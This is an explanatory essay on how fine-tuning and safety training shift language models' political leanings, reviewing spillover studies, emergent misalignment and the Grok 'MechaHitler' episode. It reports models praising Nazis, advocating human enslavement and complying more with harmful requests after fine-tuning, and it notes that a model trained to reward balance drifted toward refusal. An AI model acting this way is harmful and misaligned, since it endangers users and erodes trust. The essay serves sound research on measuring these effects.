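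Two measures that don't rely on the judge show the same result. On 159 forced-choice questions, the copy trained on right-leaning economics picked the left-wing option 23 percent of the time, the balanced copy 60 percent and the left-leaning copy 84 percent. On the survey measure that Santurkar and colleagues introduced, GPT-4.1 was 0.047 closer to Democrats than to Republicans before this training. Training on right-leaning economics reduced that gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072.

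Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers an ideological identity from the answers and applies it elsewhere. One of their results suggests that looser associations also play a part. They asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, where a person's politics would hardly affect the answer. The original model chose "right" over "left" 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent for copies trained on left-leaning economics and 47 to 49 percent for copies trained on right-leaning economics.

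Even training on the balanced answers moved the model about 0.05 to the right on average. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-wing implications. But the original model may have leaned left, and learning to weigh both sides of economics may have taught it to do the same on other subjects. Their results for Gemma 3, a smaller open model, fit this explanation. Gemma began at 0.58 on the scale, and training on balanced economics brought it to 0.52, closer to the middle than training on right-leaning economics did (0.54).

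Tone also affected the size of the shift. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, keeping the content, GPT-4.1's average shift to the right fell from about 0.05 to under 0.02. The slanted answers also had less effect in that style. Developers usually write refusals in the assistant's ordinary voice, so this is some evidence against large political spillover from harmlessness data.

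The researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as "What do you think about Jewish people?", and sampled 20 answers to each. The copy trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time and the left-leaning copy 1 percent, while the original model and the balanced copy gave none. The contrast partly reflects the choice of questions. Seven are about ethnic groups, immigrants, women or transgender people, and the eighth is about gay marriage, all subjects on which the far right has more to say than the far left. On a separate set of prompts designed to draw out far-left views, the left-leaning copy scored 0.37 for extremity, compared with 0.11 for the original. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, it wrote that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

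Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of training on them. They recommend this as a low-effort way to preview the direction of spillover. For left-leaning economics, prompting produced most of the shift that training did. The preview worked poorly for right-leaning economics, where prompting moved answers on criminal justice 0.11 to the left, while training moved them 0.31 to the right, the largest shift that the economics data produced.

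### Workplace advice, business questions and dilution

A company is unlikely to train its assistant on partisan economics, so Graham and colleagues also built datasets closer to commercial use. One had 62 questions on portfolio allocation, revenue forecasts, pricing and similar topics, again with slanted and balanced answers. The right-leaning version moved the model 0.14 to the right on unrelated subjects, and the left-leaning version moved it 0.13 to the left, about three quarters of the effect of academic economics. The balanced version had almost no effect. Ordinary business data therefore doesn't necessarily shift a model's politics, but it can if the answers are slanted, even in a way that a busy manager might overlook.

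The other dataset most resembles harmlessness data. It has 50 questions for a human resources adviser, whose answers emphasise inclusion and treat individual complaints as signs of systemic problems. When asked what to do about staff who object to a colleague's pronouns, the adviser replies that using the right pronouns is a baseline expectation of respect and that misgendering causes real harm. Training on these answers moved the model 0.15 to the left, almost as far as training on left-leaning economics did.

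Many refusals give reasons of this kind, so the result makes the conjecture about harmlessness training more plausible, but it does not test it directly. The answers in this dataset take sides on contested issues, such as pronouns and the causes of differences between men's and women's careers, whereas a refusal to write a slur need not. The researchers also had no balanced version of the dataset, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the adviser's positions and how much from the caring tone.

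Adding unrelated examples to the training data weakens the effect. When Graham and colleagues added 200 examples of general help with programming and everyday tasks to the 200 economics examples, the left-leaning copy kept about half of its average shift. The right-leaning copy kept a significant shift on only two of the ten subjects. The number of economics examples stayed the same, so their share of the data must matter too. Safety examples make up only around 1 percent of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 and Beam, although they can number in the thousands.

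### Neurons that serve several topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside models for the cause of spillover, which they call cross-topic coupling. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

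The researchers trained two copies of a model on a single topic, one on left-leaning answers and the other on right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same text and recorded the activity of each neuron, a small unit inside the model whose output varies with the text. Neurons whose activity differed strongly between the copies were treated as candidates that might carry political stance. The researchers repeated this for all six topics. They classed candidates that stood out every time as general political neurons and the rest as topic-specific. In four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, about 4.35 percent of neurons were general and 0.65 percent were topic-specific.

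To test whether these neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers copied the neurons' activity from a right-trained version into the original model as it answered. Copying the general neurons' activity moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mostly moved answers on their own topic. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the activity of these neurons.

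Their remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during training, so that only the rest of the model can learn. They measured coupling by the typical change in stance on the five topics left out of training, using a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right):

coupling = √( average of (stance after − stance before)² )

For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on right-leaning answers gave an average coupling of 0.63. Freezing the general neurons reduced it to 0.42, while the trained topic still shifted as intended. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not help (0.69). Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20 percent, which seems to mean a drop of 0.20 on this scale. Relative to the original coupling, the reduction is about a third for this model and up to 40 percent for the others, so most of the coupling remained.

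Some of the spread may be legitimate, because the topics overlap. One question in the crime set asks whether the justice system treats Black people fairly, so a model trained on crime has also learned something about race. Crime produced the most coupling of any topic in Llama 3.1 8B (0.85). The scoring may also exaggerate the spread, since the judge had to label every answer left or right.

The method could still help test the conjecture about refusals. If cautious answers lead the model to imitate a left-leaning speaker, harmlessness training should change the activity of the general political neurons, and freezing them should reduce any shift on unrelated issues. Zhang and colleagues trained only on openly political answers, so they have no evidence on either prediction.

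### Sports teams and a president's prose style

If models learn which opinions and identities go together, training on an identity alone should shift their opinions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B. One copy learned to answer "What's your favorite sports team?" with teams from the American South, and another with teams from coastal states. Each copy was trained on just under 100 examples. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

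The prediction failed. Terry asked nine questions chosen in advance, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9. On several questions, both copies moved well away from the original, but in much the same way. They became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, but also of abortion. Both often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original gave it a 5.

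The models may have lacked a strong link between teams and politics, though at least one other model had learned it. According to *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), ChatGPT's refusals to fans of the Dallas Cowboys, a team with a conservative following, resembled its refusals to people who said they were conservative. Terry offers two simpler explanations. The training examples taught the model to state preferences without hedging, which alone could change its answers to political questions. The training may also have made the model less coherent. When asked to explain its score of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes replied that the score should have been a 9.

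The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about the argument for spillover, because a model can change its political answers after training on unrelated data without adopting the politics people associate with that data. Someone who had tested only the coastal copy, and only on abortion and ICE, would have reported that the prediction came true.

Style can have a clearer effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that training models on unpopular tastes made them give harmful answers on other subjects. Control experiments suggested that the cause was the tastes' unpopularity. The work was a summer fellowship project at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

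Another experiment from the fellowship used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. An AI judge labelled almost all of the rewrites politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. GPT-4.1 nevertheless scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass after training on the rewrites. The effect was smaller when half of the excerpts kept Wallace's original wording.

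This experiment is the nearest parallel to the claim that training a model to write cautiously could also give it left-wing opinions, but it is a loose one. Trump is one of the most famous politicians in the world, so his style is unusually closely tied to his politics, whereas millions of people of every political view write polite, hedged prose. The experiment also relied on the Political Compass, which is an unreliable test, and did not include another blunt style, such as a sports commentator's, for comparison.

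### Insecure code and praise for Nazis

Training can also undo harmlessness, with much more dramatic political results. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Fortune (2025) reported that the models then expressed support for Nazis, encouraged self-harm and advocated enslaving humans, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. According to NDTV, the models gave such answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

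*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the effect did not arise in the controls, where the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. A programmer can help a student by using flawed code in a lesson, but does harm by slipping the same code into a customer's product. The models seem to have generalised from the kind of person who would write the answer, as the third step of the argument requires.

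Training on harmful answers can lead models to praise Hitler, but this is weak evidence that training on harmless answers makes them liberal. Praise for Hitler is not a position on a contested issue, and almost all conservatives reject it as firmly as liberals do. The models' answers also favored machines ruling over people, which no party proposes. The models seem to have learned to answer as a villain would. The opposite would be to answer as a decent person would, and decent people can be liberal or conservative.

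A result from Graham and colleagues supports this reading. They trained GPT-4.1 on false, pseudoscientific advice about food safety. The model gave extreme answers to 69 percent of the open questions about groups of people. On the longer sets of provocative prompts, its extremity scores were almost equal, at 0.63 for far-right views and 0.60 for far-left views.

### Grok in July 2025

A well-known case involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looks similar but has a different cause. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025 to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler".

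xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the chatbot, which was active for 16 hours, and said that this was independent of the underlying language model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had added instructions telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It also made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, some of them extremist, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* explains.

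On this account, xAI changed the instructions and not the training, so the episode is not an example of spillover from training. But it could still reveal something about what the model had learned earlier. If a request for bluntness was enough to make the model talk like an antisemite, it must already have linked bluntness with antisemitism. Musk partly took this view. Maginative quotes a 12 July post in which he complained that he had spent hours on the instructions without success because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

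But Grok was also reading and echoing extremist posts, which could have produced the same output from a model with no such link. Outsiders can't separate the two causes, because xAI introduced both at once. The case is good evidence that a large political change can follow a few sentences of instructions within hours, but we can learn little from it about what harmlessness training does.

### When neutral data move the score as well

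Kamal and colleagues found that training on text with no political content changed Political Compass scores too. This is the main reason for caution about concluding that the content of the training data caused the shift in all of these experiments. They ran 2,693 tests on four small assistant models before and after further training. For each of four tasks, they chose a political and a neutral dataset. The classification datasets, for example, were news articles labelled by political lean and film reviews labelled by sentiment. For question answering, they used political question-and-answer sessions and mathematics problems.

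On average across the four models, neutral data significantly changed the social score on 94 percent of tasks, and political data did so on 81 percent. Both kinds of data significantly changed the economic score on 69 percent of tasks. A researcher could not have told from a changed score alone which kind of data the model had trained on.

Kamal and colleagues' detailed results don't support their conclusion that the political content of the data makes no difference to the outcome. Two datasets can each change a score significantly but by different amounts or in opposite directions. When Llama 3 was trained on conversations, the neutral set moved its social score 0.8 points one way and the political set moved it 1.5 points the other way. In 13 of the 15 direct comparisons reported for the social score, the model trained on political text scored significantly differently from the one trained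 on neutral text. These differences may not come from the political content, since film reviews and news articles also differ in length, vocabulary and format.

Without a control, then, a shift to the left after safety training can't be attributed to the content of the safety examples. In the economics experiment, training on right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by 0.32 on criminal justice, but training on balanced answers to the same questions moved it 0.11 in the same direction, so the slant accounts for 0.21. The same control raises the estimate for left-leaning answers from 0.20 to 0.31, which makes their effect the larger of the two.

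The equivalent experiment for harmlessness training would keep the same harmful requests and vary only the refusals. One copy of the model would learn refusals that cite harm to vulnerable groups, a second refusals that cite the law or personal responsibility, and a third a bare "I can't help with that". If all three copies moved left by the same amount, the political associations of the explanations could not be the cause. If only the first copy moved left, that would be the first direct evidence for the conjecture about a recognisable speaker.

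## How to separate intended from incidental shifts

Varying the wording of refusals could show that one kind of refusal moves a model to the left, but not whether the developer intended that shift or whether any equally harmless model would have shifted too. To answer those questions, researchers need a record of what the developer's policy requires, written before they see any results, and several versions of the same model. No published study appears to have combined both to study harmlessness training, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

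### A procedure in six steps

1. Write down which answers the policy requires. Two or more people who haven't seen the model's answers go through the test items with the developer's published policy. They mark each item as settled, such as a false claim about vaccines, or open, such as the top rate of income tax.
2. Train versions of one base model that differ only in their harmlessness data.
3. Train a control version on the same amount of neutral data, such as questions about cooking and grammar.
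4. Measure every version with several instruments, including free-text answers, matched pairs of requests and a forced-choice test.
5. Bound the effect of refusals by counting all of them as left-wing answers and then all of them as right-wing answers.
6. Repeat the training with new random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples.

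If the readers in the first step disagree about how the policy applies to an item, the item counts as open because the policy doesn't settle it.

The control is necessary because even harmless training data can change how a model behaves. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on general instructions that contained no safety-related questions. Both models became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then had one of the models answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. Its harmfulness rose much less this time, so most of the first increase probably came from the new content rather than the training process. An experiment on political shifts could use a model trained on its own answers as a second control.

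The random seed used in training can affect a model's behavior as much as the training data does. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A researcher who trained only one model on each dataset could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the data.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) give a small-scale example of good controls in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on deliberately slanted answers, written from four editorial positions between strongly progressive and strongly conservative. They trained one version with labels describing each answer's slant, a second with the same labels shuffled so that they no longer matched the answers, and a third without labels. They trained each version with five seeds and tested it on Anthropic's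 paired prompts.

With a new label that called for unbiased writing, the correctly labelled version scored 64.8 percent for even-handedness. The shuffled version scored 49.4 percent and the unlabelled one 49.8 percent, so the improvement came from the information in the labels rather than the extra text. The original model, which had seen no slanted answers, scored 82.0 percent, so correct labels recovered a little under half of the loss. These figures are only a rough guide, because one Claude model wrote the training answers and another graded the results.

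### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher trains four versions of a model and tests each on 100 political items. The score is the number of items on which the model takes the left-wing side, averaged over several seeds.

| Training data | Left share |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 54 |
| Helpfulness data and neutral data | 55 |
| Helpfulness data and harmlessness data stripped of political content | 57 |
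| Helpfulness data and all the harmlessness data | 62 |

The last three versions train on equal amounts of data, with neutral text replacing the removed content. The total shift is 8 points, from 54 to 62. Extra training of any kind accounts for 1 point (55 − 54), non-political safety data for 2 (57 − 55) and political content for 5 (62 − 57).

This division shows which data moved the model, but the researcher has to go back to the written record to learn whether the developer wanted it to move. Suppose 3 of the 8 points come from items where the policy requires a particular answer, and the model moved towards that answer. Those 3 points are intended, which leaves 5 to explain.

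| Source of the shift | Items the policy settles | Items the policy leaves open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any extra training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-political safety data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Political content | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The 5 points on open items and the 5 points from political content overlap by only 3 points. One of the 5 points on open items came from extra training. That point is incidental and has nothing to do with harmlessness, since training on cooking questions had the same effect. The other 4 could be incidental or entailed.

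To decide, the researcher also has to measure how harmless each version is. If the stripped version refuses dangerous and abusive requests as reliably as the full one, then the political content was unnecessary and its 3 points are incidental. But suppose both versions refuse to help with crimes equally reliably, and the stripped version writes demeaning jokes about immigrants on 8 percent of requests, compared with 4 percent for the full version. Someone who counts such jokes as harm can argue that some of the 3 points were a necessary result of making the model less harmful. Someone who counts only crime and injury will say the two versions are equally harmless and all 3 points are incidental. The two agree on every measurement, so more data won't settle their dispute.

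The remaining point of the shift, which comes from non-political safety data, is uncertain for a different reason. Rewording the refusals might remove it. Until someone finds wording that does, the point could be an unavoidable effect of the safety training, though failing to find such wording doesn't prove that none exists.

How much of the shift is attributed to each kind of data also depends on the order in which the researcher adds them. Suppose the researcher trains a fifth version on the political content without the other safety data, again adding neutral text to keep the total amount the same, and it scores 58. Political content then accounts for 3 points when added first (58 − 55) and 5 when added last. Non-political safety data accounts for 2 points when added first and 4 when added last (62 − 58).

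Neither order is more correct than the other, because two of the points appear only when both kinds of data are present. This may be because political remarks have a wider effect on a model that has also learned to refuse many other things. Averaging the two orders gives 4 points to political content and 3 to other safety data, but this split is only a convention, and reporting both orders is more informative. If the model trains on one kind of data after the other, the sequence could also change the final score, so the safest design is to mix the data.

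The smaller effects would be hard to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, five runs of each version give a margin of error of almost 3 points on any difference between versions. The 5 points from political content would stand out, but the effects of 1 and 2 points could be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, the researcher would need about 17 runs of each version. That is affordable for a small model but probably not for a leading one.

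### What outsiders can do

Most people who want to check a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can send it matched pairs of prompts. Anthropic has published its paired prompts, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another set built on 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. The prompts ask a model to argue both for and against each topic. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to attack Islam, saying it couldn't help with a blanket attack on "Islam or any religion". When asked the same about Christianity, it wrote a long critique with ten headings.

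A matched pair can reveal unequal treatment but not its cause. Comparing the result with the developer's published policy helps establish whether the developer intended it. OpenAI's fairness rule calls for the same standards in similar situations, so the difference between the two religions looks unintended. The model also stated a rule about all religions in its refusal and didn't follow it. This weakens a possible defense that the situations differ because Muslims are a minority in the United States and hostile material might put them at greater risk. The researchers chose this single pair as an illustration, so an outsider would need many more pairs, the date of the policy, and any standing instructions the model received.

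Outsiders can do much more with open models such as OLMo 3, whose training data and checkpoints (saved copies from each stage of training) are public. A university group could start from the base checkpoint, replace the safety examples in the post-training data with neutral ones, and follow the whole procedure. Bhatia and colleagues have released code and data that the group could reuse. The results might not carry over to a commercial model trained on different data, but they would be better evidence about causes than any number of prompts sent to a finished assistant.

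### Changing the weights in a reward

Some ways of removing an incidental shift introduce a new one. The most direct remedy is to change the reward. *From Constitutions to Control*, published in September 2026, describes how researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and gave 89 of them their own weights in the reward for their experiments. One criterion measures how fully an answer develops liberal arguments, and another does the same for conservative ones. The researchers raised the weight on one and lowered the other by the same amount.

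They tested this on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each of 1,000 political questions, they prepared a pool of answers that argued each side to different degrees, then trained the model to imitate the answer with the highest reward. The questions, pools and training settings stayed the same, so only the weights could explain a difference between versions. However, they trained each version with only one seed.

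The training questions covered 18 groups of issues, including taxation and immigration. Seven other groups, including abortion, guns and climate, appeared only in the final test. Giving conservative argument more weight moved all three models to the right on both sets, so a developer who wanted to change a model's stance on taxes alone would also need a way to limit spillover, such as freezing neurons that several topics share. Across the settings, Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of political lean that the researchers found in existing models.

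Harmfulness stayed roughly level as the political weights changed. The researchers measured it on requests for which the more helpful answer was also the less safe one, including requests involving insults and discrimination, which they had kept out of training. Part of this stability probably comes from the design. Each model also trained on answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The political weights would rarely affect the choice between a refusal and instructions for a crime, so this part of the training data was probably almost the same in every version.

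Even so, the result counts against Hagendorff's claim that a harmless model must lean left, because the researchers moved a model to the right without making it much more willing to comply with dangerous or abusive requests. Hagendorff could answer that arguing for some conservative policies is itself harmful, which would bring back the dispute about what counts as harm.

Political lean and helpfulness were not fully independent. Putting more weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative versions more liberal, especially those built on Gemma. The researchers expected some interaction, because political content and judgements about harm are related in substance. A larger weight on helpfulness may also have reduced the political weights' influence on the choice of answer, so the model stayed closer to its original, more liberal position.

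Changing the political weights can add an intended shift, depending on how they are set. The starting weights came from the models' own rankings of answers, so a developer who found that they favoured one side's arguments could make the two political weights equal and remove an incentive that nobody had chosen. Deliberately favouring one side would add a new intended shift. Equal weights might still not produce balanced answers, because other criteria could also favour one side. If the developer kept adjusting the weights until a judge rated the answers as balanced, the model would adopt the judge's idea of the political centre.

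### Balancing the training data

Another remedy is to balance the political content of the data. Ceron and colleagues counted 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones in their sample of OLMo 3's SFT data. A developer who wanted equal numbers could delete 2,766 (84 percent) of the left-leaning documents. Some of these are probably refusals of abusive requests, and deleting them could make the model more harmful. Adding 2,766 right-leaning documents instead would avoid that risk and enlarge the sample by only about 2 percent.

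Balancing the training data with equal numbers from each side removes an incidental shift if the imbalance was an accident, for example because the people who wrote the refusals shared a political outlook. But choosing equal numbers is also a political decision, since a developer could instead match the divisions in public opinion or the ratio found on the web. On questions that evidence settles, equal numbers would teach the model to treat false claims as respectable. Equal data also don't guarantee equal effects, as Bhatia and colleagues showed in their Qwen experiments. Ceron and colleagues argue for openness about what training data contain rather than for a fixed ratio.

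### Rewriting refusals as two-sided answers

A developer could also replace refusals on contested issues with answers that present both sides. The best evidence on how people receive such answers is in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026). They collected 200 prompts from Reddit posts on 20 American issues and had 7,434 people rate several models' answers. They also had GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers for each side and two-sided answers with a paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people on each side of an issue.

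| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People approved of a two-sided answer almost as much as one that took their own side, and far more than one that took the other side. The gap between the two-sided answer and the one that agreed with them was larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the two-sided answer on abortion, and liberals' approval was 14 percent lower on moving money from the police to social services. Some participants objected to including the other side at all, such as one who wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

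Stray and colleagues did not compare two-sided answers with refusals, and their results apply only to questions, not to requests for one-sided writing such as a speech. If a model was refusing one side of an open question more often than the other, a two-sided answer removes that incidental shift. Answering open questions this way is already OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy, but for a developer without such a policy, it would be a new intended shift towards neutrality. On a settled question, a two-sided answer would create the false balance that Anthropic's constitution warns against.

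### Training for neutrality

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly for equal treatment, using reinforcement learning and two judges. One judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample on the same topic, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. The other judge scored helpfulness. Rewarding balance alone pushed the model towards hedging and refusal, while rewarding helpfulness alone pushed it to adopt the prompt's slant. The researchers therefore multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so that a balanced but useless answer earned nothing.

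After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's score rose from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's paired prompts and from 20.9 to 61.5 percent on the researchers' own measure of equal framing. The second score was higher than that of any leading model they tested, but the framing was still far from equal. Instructions alone did less. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, framing became more equal but helpfulness fell by about as much.

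Training of this kind removes unequal treatment that no policy calls for, but it also introduces a new definition of balance. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning samples. If its left-leaning samples were milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would be to the right of centre, and training would push the model toward that point. Using the method therefore makes those samples part of the developer's policy, even if no one has read them.

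Although the training targeted framing and helpfulness, it also made the model's choices between American policy proposals more centrist and its implied valuations of the lives of people of different races more equal. Many developers would welcome both changes, but if their policies don't call for them, the method has introduced new incidental shifts while removing another.

Trained neutrality may also be fragile. Tam warns that revealing the user's party in conversation could bring back the partisan voice that post-training suppressed. Phan and colleagues tested only single exchanges. A better test would give the model several turns with a plainly conservative or progressive user before asking about a contested issue.

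### Whether neutrality is attainable

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers can only approximate neutrality, which they take to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Part of their case is philosophical. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, so a model that always gives the moderate view is still taking a position. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the aim of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can fully check whether a model is neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

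They also give two technical reasons. Training data and human raters introduce biases, often unintentionally. And because models choose words by probability, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer.

The argument that the middle is itself a political position is a good reason not to treat zero on a left–right scale as the goal. It is a weaker objection to equal treatment, because a model that writes equally good speeches for and against a wealth tax has not taken a moderate position on the tax. If a developer writes its policy in advance, researchers can test the model against what the developer promised without knowing what anyone at the company privately wanted.

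Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating it as a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Refusing is clear and avoids a biased answer, but it is unhelpful, and it makes the system biased overall if the refusals fall mostly on one side. Presenting every reasonable view is fairer, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may gain credibility. A developer could also label slanted answers as slanted, or let users choose among openly biased systems.

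Some people might not want a model to be neutral. Many users prefer a model that agrees with them, and companies in the United States have free speech rights of their own. If one side's information is worse, a model that treats both sides alike may have to include it.

The researchers' own test suggests that models can come close on individual answers. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 percent of its answers. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels matched people's in 75 percent of a small sample the researchers checked.

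Stray and colleagues argue for pursuing neutrality, which they define as the point of *maximum equal approval* so that a survey can test for it. First, they discard any answer if another one wins more approval from one side without losing any from the other. Among the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. In the averages above, Grok's default answers have as small a gap as the two-sided ones, but both sides like the two-sided answers better, so the first step would discard Grok's. It would also discard a refusal that pleased nobody. The two-sided answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

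They defend neutrality on practical grounds. It keeps the trust of people who disagree, and they think a source trusted by both sides is better for a society than several rival sources, each with its own followers. They accept that some AI systems should be advocates, and want only some widely used ones to be neutral.

This definition avoids the problem of the middle because it relies on approval rather than a central position. The objection that neutrality rests on values still applies. The neutral answer depends on whom the researchers survey, and it would change with public opinion. If both main parties in a country approved of persecuting a minority, the answer with the highest equal approval could defend the persecution. Stray and colleagues surveyed only Americans, and only on issues where the dispute is mainly about values.

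Researchers don't need to resolve this debate to measure a shift. In the worked example, they can establish that harmlessness data moved the model from 55 to 62 without knowing which score would be neutral. Removing the incidental part of that shift only returns the model to the score it would otherwise have had. Moving it from there to a supposed centre is a new intended shift, which the developer should state and defend in the policy.
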